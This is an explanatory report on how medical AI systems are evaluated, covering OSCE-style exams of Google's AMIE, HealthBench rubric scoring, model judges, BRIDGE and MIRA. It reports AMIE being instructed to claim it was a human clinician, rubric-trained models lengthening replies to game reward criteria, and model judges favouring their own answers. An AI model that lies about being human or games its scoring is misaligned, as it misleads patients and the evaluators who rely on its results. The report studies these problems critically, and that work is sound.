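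These results don't show that people make better decisions afterwards, and there is some reason to worry that they don't. *Is That Clear?* (2026) studied what happens when an AI assistant asks clarifying questions before it answers. People felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the answer and were more likely to accept a wrong one unchanged. If the same is true of health advice, a model that interviews its users well will have more influence over them, which is dangerous when its advice is wrong.

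Using a chatbot may also affect a patient's later visit to the doctor. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot and asked physicians about the visits. Physicians found that patients who had prepared with AI were easier to talk to and described their symptoms more clearly, but were less likely to follow medical advice. That could mean they avoided unnecessary treatment or turned down treatment they needed.

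The missing experiment would combine the two large studies by giving people a current model that interviews them first, as in SymptomAI, and then comparing their decisions with those of a control group, as in the Oxford trial. The result that matters for the woman with the swollen calf is whether she gets her leg scanned that day. Syfrah lists a registered trial that covers part of this experiment, in which members of the public use either DeepSeek or a search engine to work out what is wrong and where to seek care.

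## What does a structured clinical examination add?

Medical schools use the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, to test how candidates handle patients. Candidates complete a series of short timed tasks, called stations, many with an actor playing the patient, and examiners score what they do. In Miller's pyramid, the OSCE tests the "shows how" level, one above the written exam.

Google has tested AMIE, its research system for medical conversations, in three studies in the style of a structured clinical examination. Specialists rated AMIE above primary care doctors on most of their scales. The significance of that result depends on what such an exam can measure and how closely Google's studies resembled one.

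### How the exam works

In the "long case", a student spent perhaps an hour with one real patient and then answered questions from examiners. A student who happened to get an easy patient or a kind examiner did well. In 1975 Ronald Harden and colleagues at the University of Dundee proposed sending every student round the same set of stations instead. A student might take a history at one station and answer questions about it at the next. Examiners scored some of the tasks on a checklist.

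Examiners start with a blueprint, a grid that lists the skills to test and the areas of medicine to cover. At the University of Angers in France, the exam has nine stations of seven minutes each, with a one-minute pause between them. The stations cover tasks such as interviewing a patient, doing a physical examination, performing a technical procedure, reading a scan and delivering medical news (Lebdai, Bouvard and colleagues, 2023, *Objective structured clinical examination versus traditional written examinations*).

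The patient-actor learns a script that covers the patient's symptoms, history and worries, and which details to hold back until asked. Every candidate therefore meets nearly the same patient, which would be impossible on a ward.

Most structured clinical exams combine two kinds of score. A checklist records specific actions, such as "asks about recent surgery". A global rating is the examiner's overall judgement, from a clear fail to excellent. Checklists are easier to apply consistently, but they can reward thoroughness over skill. Brian Hodges and colleagues showed in 1999 that experienced doctors can score lower on checklists than trainees, because they often need fewer questions to reach a diagnosis.

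Examiners can use the global ratings to set the pass mark. Suppose a station has a 20-point checklist, and a rating of 2 means "borderline". The examiners plot every candidate's checklist score against the rating and draw the best-fitting line. If the line is

checklist score = 6 + 3 × rating,

a borderline candidate scores 12, and 12 becomes the pass mark. On a harder station everyone's checklist scores fall, so the line and the pass mark fall too.

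### A patient who refuses treatment

The woman with the clot in her calf would make a good station. The candidate is told only that she has a clot, that the team recommends a blood thinner, and that she doesn't want it. The actor playing her also knows from the script that her brother nearly bled to death on one while he had a stomach ulcer, and that she is embarrassed to be making a fuss. If the candidate starts with a lecture, the actor says "I'd just rather not" and goes quiet.

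| Task | Written question | Station |
|---|---|---|
| Find out why she refuses | The vignette gives the reason | The actor gives it only if the candidate asks and lets her finish |
| Explain the risks | The candidate picks the option "explain the risks" | The examiner hears the explanation, including any exaggeration |
| Check that she understands | The vignette states that she is thinking clearly | The actor repeats one fact wrongly, and the candidate has to notice |
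| Respond when she still refuses | Experts disagree, so the question stops earlier | Several endings can earn full marks, but threats and tricks earn none |

The first row matters most, because nobody in the station mentions a brother unless the candidate gets her to talk.

The last row works like a written answer key that only rules out bad answers, except that the actor playing the patient can also rate whether she felt pressured.

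### Why one station is not enough

A single station is a poor measure of a candidate. Somebody who is excellent with chest pain may be clumsy at breaking bad news, and seven minutes is little time to recover from a bad start. Examiners deal with this by adding stations, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much that helps. If one station has a reliability of *r*, then *k* similar stations have a reliability of

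*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Reliability runs from 0, where scores are pure noise, to 1, where a repeat of the exam would put candidates in exactly the same order. Take *r* = 0.15 as an illustration:

| Stations | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 0.80 |

Testers often want a reliability of at least 0.8 for a decision about someone's career. On these figures, reaching 0.8 takes 23 stations, or about three hours at the French pace.

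The illustration is close to what real exams achieve. Lebdai and colleagues report a reliability of 0.6 for their nine stations. In Canada, doctors who trained abroad take a ten-station OSCE when they apply for residency. Its reliability ranged from 0.63 to 0.72 in 2020 and 2021 (Gotzmann, Boulet and colleagues, 2024, *Conducting an objective structured clinical examination under COVID-restricted conditions*). By the formula, a single station in these exams has a reliability of roughly 0.14 to 0.20.

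Pass-fail decisions are more dependable than exact scores, because most candidates are not near the pass mark. Gotzmann and colleagues estimate that 89% to 93% of candidates in the Canadian exam get the right result. About one in ten therefore pass when they should fail or fail when they should pass.

### What the exam adds for human doctors

Lebdai and colleagues compared OSCE scores with written exam scores in 400 final-year students. OSCE scores had a correlation of 0.4 with scores on written clinical cases and 0.3 with scores on a paper about reading research articles. The researchers conclude that the OSCE isn't redundant with written exams.

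The conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation makes the exams look more different than they are, because random error in either score lowers it. To correct for this, testers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With a reliability of 0.6 for the OSCE and an assumed 0.8 for the written cases, the corrected correlation is about 0.58, so the abilities the exams measure overlap a good deal but are far from identical.

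The same students had sat a practice OSCE six months before the real one, and their scores on the two OSCEs also had a correlation of only 0.4. Discriminant validity requires two OSCEs to correlate more closely with each other than either does with a written paper, and these didn't. This may be partly because students improved by different amounts between the two OSCEs. Still, a low correlation with written exams can't by itself show that an OSCE measures a separate clinical skill.

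Better evidence comes from following doctors into practice. Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) tracked 3,424 doctors in Ontario and Quebec who had taken Canada's national clinical skills exam in the 1990s. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication had 38% more complaints that the regulators judged valid. The communication score still predicted complaints after the researchers accounted for written exam scores, so the stations measured something the written paper missed. The clinical decision-making section of the written paper also predicted complaints.

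The United States nevertheless gave up its national exam of this kind. Step 2 Clinical Skills had been compulsory for American medical graduates since 2004. Its sponsors suspended it in 2020 because of COVID-19 and announced in January 2021 that they would not bring it back. Critics had complained for years that students paid about $1,300, plus travel to one of a handful of test centres, for an exam that about 95% of American students passed at the first attempt. Gotzmann and colleagues say the USMLE programme is now trying to cover some of the same skills in its other exams. Canada also cancelled its general skills exam for medical graduates after trying to move it online, but kept the one for doctors trained abroad.

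Structured clinical examinations take a lot of money, staff and time. *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students* (Yokose, Hirosawa and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of up to €10,000 for an exam and over €100 per candidate. Angers needs about 100 teachers for each session. With nine students on the circuit at once, a year group of 222 would take 25 rounds, or about 30 hours if the school ran only one circuit.

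Little of this applies to an AI system. American regulators could drop the national exam partly because medical schools also watch their students with patients, and nobody does that for a model by default. The cost is also easier to justify when a single candidate may go on to talk to millions of people. A company about to release a medical chatbot could easily afford to test it on a few hundred stations, more than any student could sit.

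### AMIE's first exam

In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) describe the first version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which they built on PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. They trained it partly on real transcripts and exam questions, and partly on simulated conversations in which it played the patient, the doctor and a moderator who decided when to stop. It also played a critic, which was given the correct diagnosis and told the "doctor" how to improve. Each round of training used 11,686 of these conversations, covering 5,230 conditions. When it talks to a patient, AMIE first summarises the information it has and what is missing, then drafts a reply and revises it.

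Two OSCE centres in Canada and India supplied most of the exam's 159 scenarios, and the rest came from British sample material. Twenty actors played the patients. Each scenario was run twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order. Each consultation lasted up to 20 minutes, and the actors did not know which one they were talking to. Afterwards, AMIE and the doctor each filled in a form with a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a plan. Three specialists rated both consultations without knowing who had conducted them.

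The specialists rated AMIE significantly better on 30 of 32 scales, and the patient-actors on 25 of 26. The scales covered history-taking, diagnosis, management, clarity and empathy. The specialists found no significant difference in whether the candidates invented facts or correctly judged the need to see the patient in person or by video.

AMIE also put the correct diagnosis first more often than the doctors did. Comparisons of longer lists are less fair, because AMIE always gave ten diagnoses and the doctors gave 5.4 on average.

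To find out why AMIE did better, Tu and colleagues gave it the transcripts of the doctors' consultations and asked it for a list of possible diagnoses. These lists were about as accurate as those from its own consultations, which suggests that the doctors had asked good enough questions but AMIE made better use of the answers. Shortened conversations gave similar results. Ten turns were usually enough for an accurate list, whether AMIE or a doctor asked the questions.

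This is the reverse of CRAFT-MD, where GPT-4 lost accuracy mostly because facts never emerged. Google had trained AMIE to interview patients, which may explain part of the difference. However, a model judge scored these lists, and by its scores AMIE's lead over the doctors in naming the right diagnosis first was not significant. The researchers also didn't try the opposite swap, with doctors reading AMIE's transcripts. The doctors may have known more than they wrote down, since filling in a form after every chat is tedious.

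### Three visits and a treatment plan

The first exam was mostly about diagnosis. A doctor treating the woman with the clot also has to choose a drug and a dose, decide when to see her again, and change the plan if she starts to bleed. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) tested these decisions with 100 three-visit scenarios, including two about a deep vein clot.

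The new AMIE, built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, had two parts. One talked to the patient, and the other took up to about a minute to search a library of 627 clinical guidelines, draft four plans and merge them into one with references. The 21 primary care doctors could search the same library. Patient-actors returned a day or two later with new symptoms or test results, though weeks might have passed in the script.

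The preprint gives the share of cases in which a specialist approved of the plan. These are some of the results:

| What the specialist judged | Visit | AMIE | Doctors | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall | 1 | 88% | 74% | Yes |
| Appropriate treatment recommended | 2 | 85% | 71% | Yes |
| Treatment precise enough | 3 | 91% | 70% | Yes |
| Treatment in line with guidelines | 3 | 93% | 81% | Yes |
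| Inappropriate tests avoided | 3 | 83% | 86% | No |

AMIE's most consistent lead was in precision. A doctor might write "start a blood thinner", while AMIE tended to name the drug, the dose, the duration and the date of the next check. This detail is useful to whoever carries out the plan. The exam's written form also favours AMIE, because doctors in a clinic prescribe through software that requires a dose, so they don't have to remember to include one.

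The guideline scores have a similar weakness. AMIE's software required it to attach references to its plan, and one scale measured whether the plan referred to a guideline. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*, Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at Edinburgh, calls the comparison somewhat asymmetric for this reason. The guidelines were also all British, while the doctors worked in Canada and India.

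*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) is the final version, published in *Nature*, and has three specialists per case instead of the preprint's one. Both versions describe AMIE's management reasoning as non-inferior to the doctors'. In trials, this term usually means that a result was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. The preprint tested only for differences, so there it means that the doctors weren't significantly better on any scale.

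The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports "almost perfect" agreement among the specialists on 41 of 46 scales. The number sounds more reassuring than it is. What the researchers measured was whether the specialists agreed that AMIE was at least as good as the doctor, with ties counting in AMIE's favour. The statistic they used, Randolph's κ, treats 50% agreement as chance. For a yes-or-no judgement it is

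κ = 2 × (share of pairs that agree) − 1.

The specialists mostly favoured AMIE or called a tie, but the high κ doesn't show that they could agree on which cases AMIE had handled badly. If two specialists answered at random, each choosing "at least as good" 95% of the time, they would agree in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases, and κ would be 0.81, which counts as almost perfect.

### Photographs and heart tracings

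Patients who chat with a doctor online often send pictures. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), Google tested a version of AMIE that could request and interpret images. The 105 scenarios included skin photographs, electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) and clinical documents. AMIE kept a hidden running summary of the case, listed missing information, requested an image if that would help, and revised its list of diagnoses after receiving it.

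Specialists rated AMIE above primary care doctors on 29 of 32 general scales and on 7 of 9 scales about the images and documents. Including images and documents removes one limitation of the earlier exams. If the woman with the calf pain sent a photograph of both legs, AMIE might spot the swelling before she mentioned it.

### Was it a fair exam?

The doctors were unfamiliar with consulting by text. They normally see patients in person or speak to them by phone or video, and use text for things like repeat prescriptions. They had two pilot sessions before the first study, while AMIE had trained on thousands of typed consultations. Practice can matter a good deal in this kind of exam. The French students' average rose by about half a standard deviation, from 11.7 to 12.6 out of 20, after one practice OSCE, although they also had six more months of medical school. Tu and colleagues accept that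 the doctors might have done better with proper training in the format.

Text also removes what a doctor learns by looking and listening. An experienced doctor can learn something from the shaky voice of a patient who says "I'm fine", but a chat shows only the words. Chat was still a realistic test of AMIE, because most people talk to AI systems that way, but it was a much less realistic test of the doctors. The claim that AMIE did better depends on the test being realistic for both.

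Nobody could examine the patient, either. The Canadian exam had the same problem during the pandemic, so candidates described how they would examine a patient and the examiner told them what they would have found. The exam remained about as reliable as before, but its organisers accepted that they were now testing candidates' reasoning about a physical examination instead of their ability to do one, and they set a new pass mark. AMIE's exams need to be read in the same way, because AMIE can tell the woman to have her calf measured and pressed but can't do either itself.

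Medical students, residents and nurse practitioners with OSCE experience played the patients in the first study. They knew their scripts and understood medical questions, unlike the members of the public in the Oxford trial, who left out important symptoms and misread the advice. The management study improved on this by making one scenario in each pair harder, with a patient who gave inconsistent information or had several illnesses at once. These patients were still scripted, however. In AI simulations, the first version of AMIE made less accurate diagnoses when the patient spoke poor English. Google has since tried AMIE with real clinic patients, in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*.

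Only 13 of the 159 scenarios in the first study had no new disease to find, whereas much of a primary care doctor's work is establishing that nothing serious is wrong. AMIE seemed to do well on the ten scenarios that Tu and colleagues analysed separately, but ten is too few to be sure.

Raters may have partly rewarded length. AMIE wrote longer and more neatly organised replies than the doctors, and Tu and colleagues suggest that this could have made it look as if it had spent more time on the patient. Patients tend to be happier with doctors who give them more time. This effect would also spread across many scales, since a rater impressed by a thorough reply may mark it up for empathy, clarity and professionalism together. AMIE's better scores on 30 of 32 scales are therefore much weaker evidence than 30 independent results would be. Researchers could test for this effect by limiting both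 sides to the same number of words, or by letting the doctors use software that expands their notes into full sentences.

Some doubts concern the doctors in the study. *Nature* has published the referees' reports on *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026). One referee, a physician, read two sample scenarios in full. The referee found the doctor's conduct in one highly questionable, because the doctor jumped to a conclusion without asking further questions. The doctor in the other seemed much more normal. The referee also tried AMIE and found it slow, and its many questions reminded the referee of a medical student. One odd transcript doesn't discredit the study, but it is a reason to want to see all the transcripts. Google eventually agreed to release the scenarios and AMIE's responses.

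Each doctor also took part in only about eight scenarios in the first study and five in the second. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.59 for eight scenarios. That is enough to compare AMIE with the doctors as a group, but not to tell whether AMIE was better than the best of them.

Finally, Google both built the AI system and ran its exam. Medical schools also examine their own students, but a licensing board usually examines them again. Google took sensible precautions, using scenarios from outside providers, random order and raters who didn't know whose work they were marking. But outsiders can't repeat the test because the system isn't public, and Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre told the Science Media Centre that this makes independent evaluation impossible.

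### How much of it was AMIE?

The first two versions of AMIE ran on language models that are now years old, so current systems might do considerably better. The referees asked whether AMIE's special training and two-part design were still worth having. In reply, the researchers re-created the management exam with AI patients and an AI examiner, and used it to compare twelve set-ups. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer general model, did substantially better on its own than the older model did with AMIE's training. On a separate multiple-choice test about medicines, GPT-5 and an updated AMIE both scored 76.3% when they could consult drug labels.

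This suggests that general progress in language models accounts for much of what AMIE can do, and one of the referees drew the same conclusion. If so, ordinary chatbots may already be capable of similar consultations without having been tested on patient-actors. But the simulated exam is weak support for this idea, because Gemini 2.5 Flash took the exam, played the patient and did the marking, and a model may favour answers that resemble its own.

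### Ethics and communication stations

The specialists and patient-actors who assessed AMIE rated communication, including empathy, attention to the patient's concerns and, in the management study, shared decision-making. These ratings are relevant to the woman who refuses treatment, but they came from consultations about diagnosing and treating a disease, where the patient generally wanted help.

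AMIE, the system with the most extensive published record on patient-actors, has not been tested on an ethics station. Every scenario in the first study had a correct diagnosis. The management study's supplement lists its scenarios by disease, from asthma to Parkinson's, and labels none as a test of consent, confidentiality or capacity. The third study focused on images and documents. Medical schools set ethics stations, and the British PACES exam, from which Google borrowed some of its rating scales, includes encounters about communication and ethics.

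The evidence on how models handle ethical problems still comes from written cases. Those cases raised concerns about patients' autonomy, and a clinical examination station would be a good way to follow them up. An examiner could see whether a model that writes sensibly about informed refusal also stops pressing a frightened patient after she refuses a second time.

The AMIE exams also raised an ethical question. To keep the actors from knowing which candidate was the machine, the first study barred both AMIE and the doctors from revealing whether they were human. In the management study, AMIE was instructed to say it was a human clinician if anyone asked. This is defensible in an experiment with actors. But the actors also filled in a questionnaire from Britain's General Medical Council about whether their doctor was honest and trustworthy, so AMIE could get full marks for seeming honest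 while following an instruction to lie.

### Can an AI examiner mark the stations?

Examiners account for a large part of an OSCE's cost, so schools would like software to do some of the marking. Automated marking would also make it practical to test every new AI model on hundreds of stations. Yokose and colleagues tried automated marking at a Japanese university. Eleven students interviewed an actor playing a patient with abdominal pain and wrote up their notes. Pairs of physicians watched the videos, read the notes and agreed on scores, while ChatGPT-4 marked the transcripts and notes on the same six scales.

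| Scale (1 to 6) | ChatGPT-4, median | Physicians, median | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication and care | 5 | 5 | 0.00 |
| History-taking | 5 | 5 | 0.36 |
| Physical examination | 4 | 4 | −0.03 |
| Patient notes | 6 | 4 | −0.09 |
| Clinical reasoning | 5 | 4 | 0.03 |
| Management | 6 | 4 | 0.12 |

The last column gives the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two markers give every student the same score and about 0 when their scores are unrelated. On communication, the typical scores matched but the correlation was zero, so the model and the physicians gave their high marks to different students. ChatGPT-4 also marked more generously, with a median total of 30 out of 36 compared with the physicians' 24. Half of its totals fell between 29 and 31, and scores that high and that close together are no use for deciding who should pass.

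The study is too small to settle the question. With 11 students, the agreement on history-taking could plausibly be anywhere from −0.32 to 0.78. The researchers used the model in January 2024, and it couldn't see the videos, so it could not properly assess physical examination. The physicians discussed their scores within each pair, so the study also doesn't measure how well two physicians agree when they mark alone.

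Google's experience points to a different problem, bias towards text written by AI. While designing the management system, the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to choose between AMIE's plans and the reference plans that came with the scenarios. It preferred AMIE's plans 75% to 95% of the time on average, depending on the set-up. The researchers attributed this to model judges' known tendency to favour machine-written and longer answers. They used the scores only to compare versions of AMIE, not as proof that its plans were better than the reference plans.

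An AI examiner is most likely to be useful on narrow items that a transcript can settle, such as whether the candidate asked about recent surgery. A school could check a sample of those marks by hand. It is harder to judge whether the candidate let the woman finish talking about her brother, because a transcript doesn't show the pause in which she decided to go on.

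## What do graded free-text answers and tests on patient records add?

Patient-actors are expensive, so researchers mostly test models in cheaper ways. They can collect a model's written replies to health questions and have another model mark them against a rubric, or run the model on real hospital records and compare its output with what clinicians wrote.

### How HealthBench scores a reply

The best-known rubric test is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The conversations imitate a patient or clinician talking to a model.

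Each conversation stops at a message from the user, and the model writes the next reply. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, explain the scoring. Physicians write criteria for that particular conversation and give each one a number of points, positive for things a good reply should include and negative for errors and dangerous advice. A model judge then decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and

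case score = points for all criteria met / total positive points available.

The model's overall score is the average across cases, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the woman with the swollen calf writes, "My calf hurts, I think I pulled a muscle. Should I rest it?" An invented rubric might mark two replies like this:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about recent surgery, long journeys or earlier clots | +8 | No | Yes |
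| Tells her to see a doctor today if the calf is swollen | +6 | No | Yes |
| Says to call an ambulance if she becomes breathless | +4 | Yes | No |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells her it is a pulled muscle without asking anything | −8 | Yes | No |
| **Total** | | −2 | 16 |
| **Score (total / 20)** | | −10% | 80% |

Reply A gains points for plain language and a correct emergency warning, but loses more for false reassurance. The 8 penalty points are separate from the 20 available, so a single case can score below zero.

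This kind of marking covers several things that an answer key handles badly. Reply A loses 14 possible points for what it leaves out. Reply B gets the most points for asking a question, which nobody had to list as an option. The rubric also gives credit for tone and the right level of urgency.

But HealthBench marks only one reply. The model gets 8 points for asking about surgery, and then the conversation ends, so the score doesn't show how the model would use her answer or whether she would get her leg scanned.

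### Physicians disagree about the marks

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 physicians' verdicts on whether replies met particular criteria. At least two physicians judged each of 29,511 reply-criterion pairs, and they disagreed on 22.5% of them.

Chance alone could account for much of the agreement on the other 77.5%. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people marking criteria as met at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²).

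Physicians disagreed most often about whether a reply had asked for missing information (30.0%), followed by emergency referrals (25.8%). These are two of the main abilities that rubrics are supposed to add to what exams test.

Differences between physicians, such as how strictly they marked, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and most of the rest depended on the particular case. The odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Adding context to the conversations might therefore reduce disagreement a little, but it would also make them less like the messages patients send.

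Criteria also reflect the health system of the people who wrote them. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, changing details such as emergency numbers, available drugs and blood pressure guidelines, and compared the result with a plain machine translation. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the edited criteria, compared with 7.3% when the same replies were marked again. The 18 models still stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (Kendall's τ). A translated rubric can therefore produce a reasonably good ranking of models but wrong verdicts on many individual replies.

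### Do longer replies score higher?

Rubrics may favour long replies, as a critic of o1-preview's high score on management cases argued. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* tested this by asking two models for concise, default or detailed answers. The detailed answers were three to four times as long as the concise ones and scored higher.

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question also tended to score higher, seemingly because they covered more of the criteria and not because judges reward padding. Two models with very different writing styles got almost the same average. One wrote about 230 characters per answer and scored 0.875, and the other wrote about 520 and scored 0.868.

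Even so, an answer that meets more criteria isn't always better for the patient. It earns the same credit whether a warning about breathlessness appears in the first line or the thirtieth, which a worried person may never reach.

OpenAI therefore penalises long replies in HealthBench Professional, the 2026 successor to HealthBench that tests clinicians' tasks. According to *MDIA* (2026), a reply loses 0.00294 percentage points for every character beyond 2,000, so a 4,000-character reply loses about 6 points.

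A length penalty like this can change how models rank. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies a steeper one to HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench. KMed-31B, a medical model, lost roughly 16 points because its replies averaged about 4,100 characters. It had ranked above GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but after the adjustment it scored 25.3, compared with 41.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32.0 for Claude Opus 5.

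Developers can also raise a system's score by shortening its replies to reduce the length penalty. MDIA, a system of several cooperating models, had instructions to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, cutting filler but keeping doses and warning signs. Its average reply shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, which by itself would reduce the penalty by nearly 5 points. That gain doesn't mean the system knows more medicine, though clinicians may well prefer the shorter replies.

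Training a model on rubric scores seems to make its replies longer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average reply on HealthBench grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters during training. In the paper's main experiment, longer replies met more of the criteria that reward including something, but did no better on the criteria about leaving something out. The extra claims in a longer reply may also be wrong.

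### Errors that nobody anticipated

A rubric reliably penalises only the errors its writer anticipated. If Reply B also told the woman to take ten times the normal dose of a painkiller, it would still score 80%, because no criterion mentions painkillers.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often rubric grading misses medical errors. They had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from HealthBench and two similar tests, and used another model to plant one medical error in a copy of each answer. A model judge then marked both versions with the same rubric. The most common result was that both versions got the same score.

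The original beat the damaged copy 60% of the time on HealthBench, counting ties as half, compared with 50% expected by chance. The result was close to 50% on HealthBench Professional, which averages about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in HealthBench, and so has fewer chances to catch a mistake.

Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, examined 117 pairs. In 80% of their reviews, they said the planted error would change the diagnosis or the patient's management. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although the reviewers agreed strongly that these mattered. Rubrics did better on errors their writers could foresee, such as telling a patient to wait when the problem was urgent.

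These results show that an answer can get a high score even if it contains a dangerous sentence. They don't give the error rate of HealthBench scores, because the mistakes were planted and models may make different ones on their own.

Farrow and colleagues also checked each claim against web searches, using pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. This caught about 78% of the planted errors but also flagged something in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified the originals.

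Grading with a rubric seems to work better than asking a model for one overall verdict. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a rubric-based judge matched physicians' opinions more closely than a judge that gave a single overall mark. The single-mark judge also missed some critical errors. A sensible improvement would be to keep the rubric and add a separate check of the facts.

### Who does the marking?

AI models used to grade answers vary in strictness. *MAM-AI* (2026) compared five of them with physicians on 6,853 HealthBench verdicts. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. GPT-5 marked nearly 19 percentage points fewer, while the largest open models marked too many. Overall agreement can hide such faults, because a judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with the physicians 77% of the time.

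GPT-5.4 mini, used as a judge, agreed with trained human annotators on 95% of 3,864 rubric items in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026). But the check covered only one model's answers, so it provides little evidence about whether a judge treats different models fairly.

AI models that grade free-text answers may favour their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 real questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question with their sources hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. Because this compares rankings of the same answers, differences in answer quality can't explain the gap. The bias appeared both with and without a rubric.

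These were rankings, so they don't show how many HealthBench points a biased judge would add. They also measured a model's preference for its own answers, not for those of other models from the same company. But OpenAI wrote HealthBench, used its own GPT-4.1 as the judge, and then reported that its latest models outperformed doctors (The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*). In April 2026, it released HealthBench Professional alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians and reported that the product outperformed physicians on the new benchmark (Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*).

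The comparison with doctors is also awkward because they rarely write chatbot-style replies. In OpenAI's favour, practising physicians wrote the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1, the model used as judge, agreed with physicians roughly as well as physicians agreed with each other. Outsiders can also rerun HealthBench with a different judge, but they can't repeat Google's tests of AMIE.

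### BRIDGE: a score of 44.8

BRIDGE, a benchmark from Mass General Brigham, uses existing hospital notes, case reports and online consultations between patients and doctors. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built it by turning 59 such datasets in nine languages into 87 tasks, and tested 95 models on it. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the study in June 2026.

Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reported that the best model scored as high as 92 on medical exams but only 44.8% on BRIDGE, and so handled fewer than half of the clinical tasks. In the preprint, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the 44.8, but the exam score of 92 came from DeepSeek-R1, which scored 44.2 on BRIDGE. Mixing up the models barely changes the gap, but the "fewer than half" claim is a more serious mistake, because 44.8 is an average of scores that measure different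 things.

| Type of task | Best score without worked examples |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether one statement follows from another | 87.6 |
| Sorting text into categories, such as diagnoses | 70.9 |
| Finding and labelling medical terms | 49.4 |
| Summarising | 34.7 |
| Answering questions in free text | 18.4 |
| Assigning standard medical codes | 9.9 |

The first two rows show the tasks most like exam questions, where the model picks from a fixed set of answers, and the best scores there are much closer to exam scores. The low scores for summaries and free-text answers are hard to interpret because researchers have often scored such text by how many words it shares with a reference answer. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Medmarks* that this method tends to fail when two texts say the same thing in different words.

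Models also seem to lose some marks because the instructions are unfamiliar. When Wu and colleagues put five randomly chosen worked examples in the prompt, 91 of the 95 models improved, and the best overall score rose to 55.5. Five examples can show a model which labels to use and how to lay out an answer, but they add little medical knowledge. Even with examples, accuracy on medical coding was only about 15%. The models had to produce the codes from memory, whereas human coders can look them up.

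Nobody gave the tasks to clinicians, so there is no human score or pass mark for comparison. The gap between 44.8 and 92 therefore doesn't measure how much worse a model does with real patients. The matched hospital cases of Alaa and colleagues, despite their faults, come closer to measuring that. BRIDGE does show that reading and processing records takes skills that an exam hardly tests, and that models from 2025 and earlier did poorly on some of them.

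### MIRA: 88% on hospital records

MIRA, an agent built by a team led by TU Dresden, did far better on real records. An agent uses a language model to take actions as well as write text. *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes how the team rebuilt more than 500 real emergency cases inside a simulated hospital computer system. MIRA questions a virtual patient, orders and interprets tests, and decides on drugs, procedures and admission. It can choose from more than 85,000 possible actions, so the list of options helps it very little.

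Physicians worked through 311 of the cases with the same tools. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* gives the results:

| Candidate | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| MIRA | 87.8% |
| Four experienced specialists | 78.1% |
| Mixed team of residents and specialists | 71.1% |

MIRA's lead over the specialists amounts to about 30 patients. Its accuracy on the full set ranged from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia. Specialists who didn't know whose recommendations they were reading found no dangerous drug interactions. MIRA never missed a patient who needed admission, but it departed from best practice for a small share of patients.

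Several features of the test may have favoured MIRA. The records come from a public dataset, so the models behind MIRA, GPT-4o and o1-preview, may have seen them in training. The physicians were used to German emergency departments, while the records are American. The virtual patient probably also gave tidier answers than a real person in pain would. All the cases came from eight disease categories, so the test can't show how often MIRA would diagnose one of these diseases in someone with a minor complaint.

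The answer key is also flawed, because the recorded diagnosis can reflect information that arrived later, as *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) notes in its test of a newer system on similar admissions. Either MIRA or a physician could therefore lose a mark for a conclusion that was reasonable at the time. Nobody outside the study team can check the cases where they differed, because the list of admissions the physicians read isn't public.

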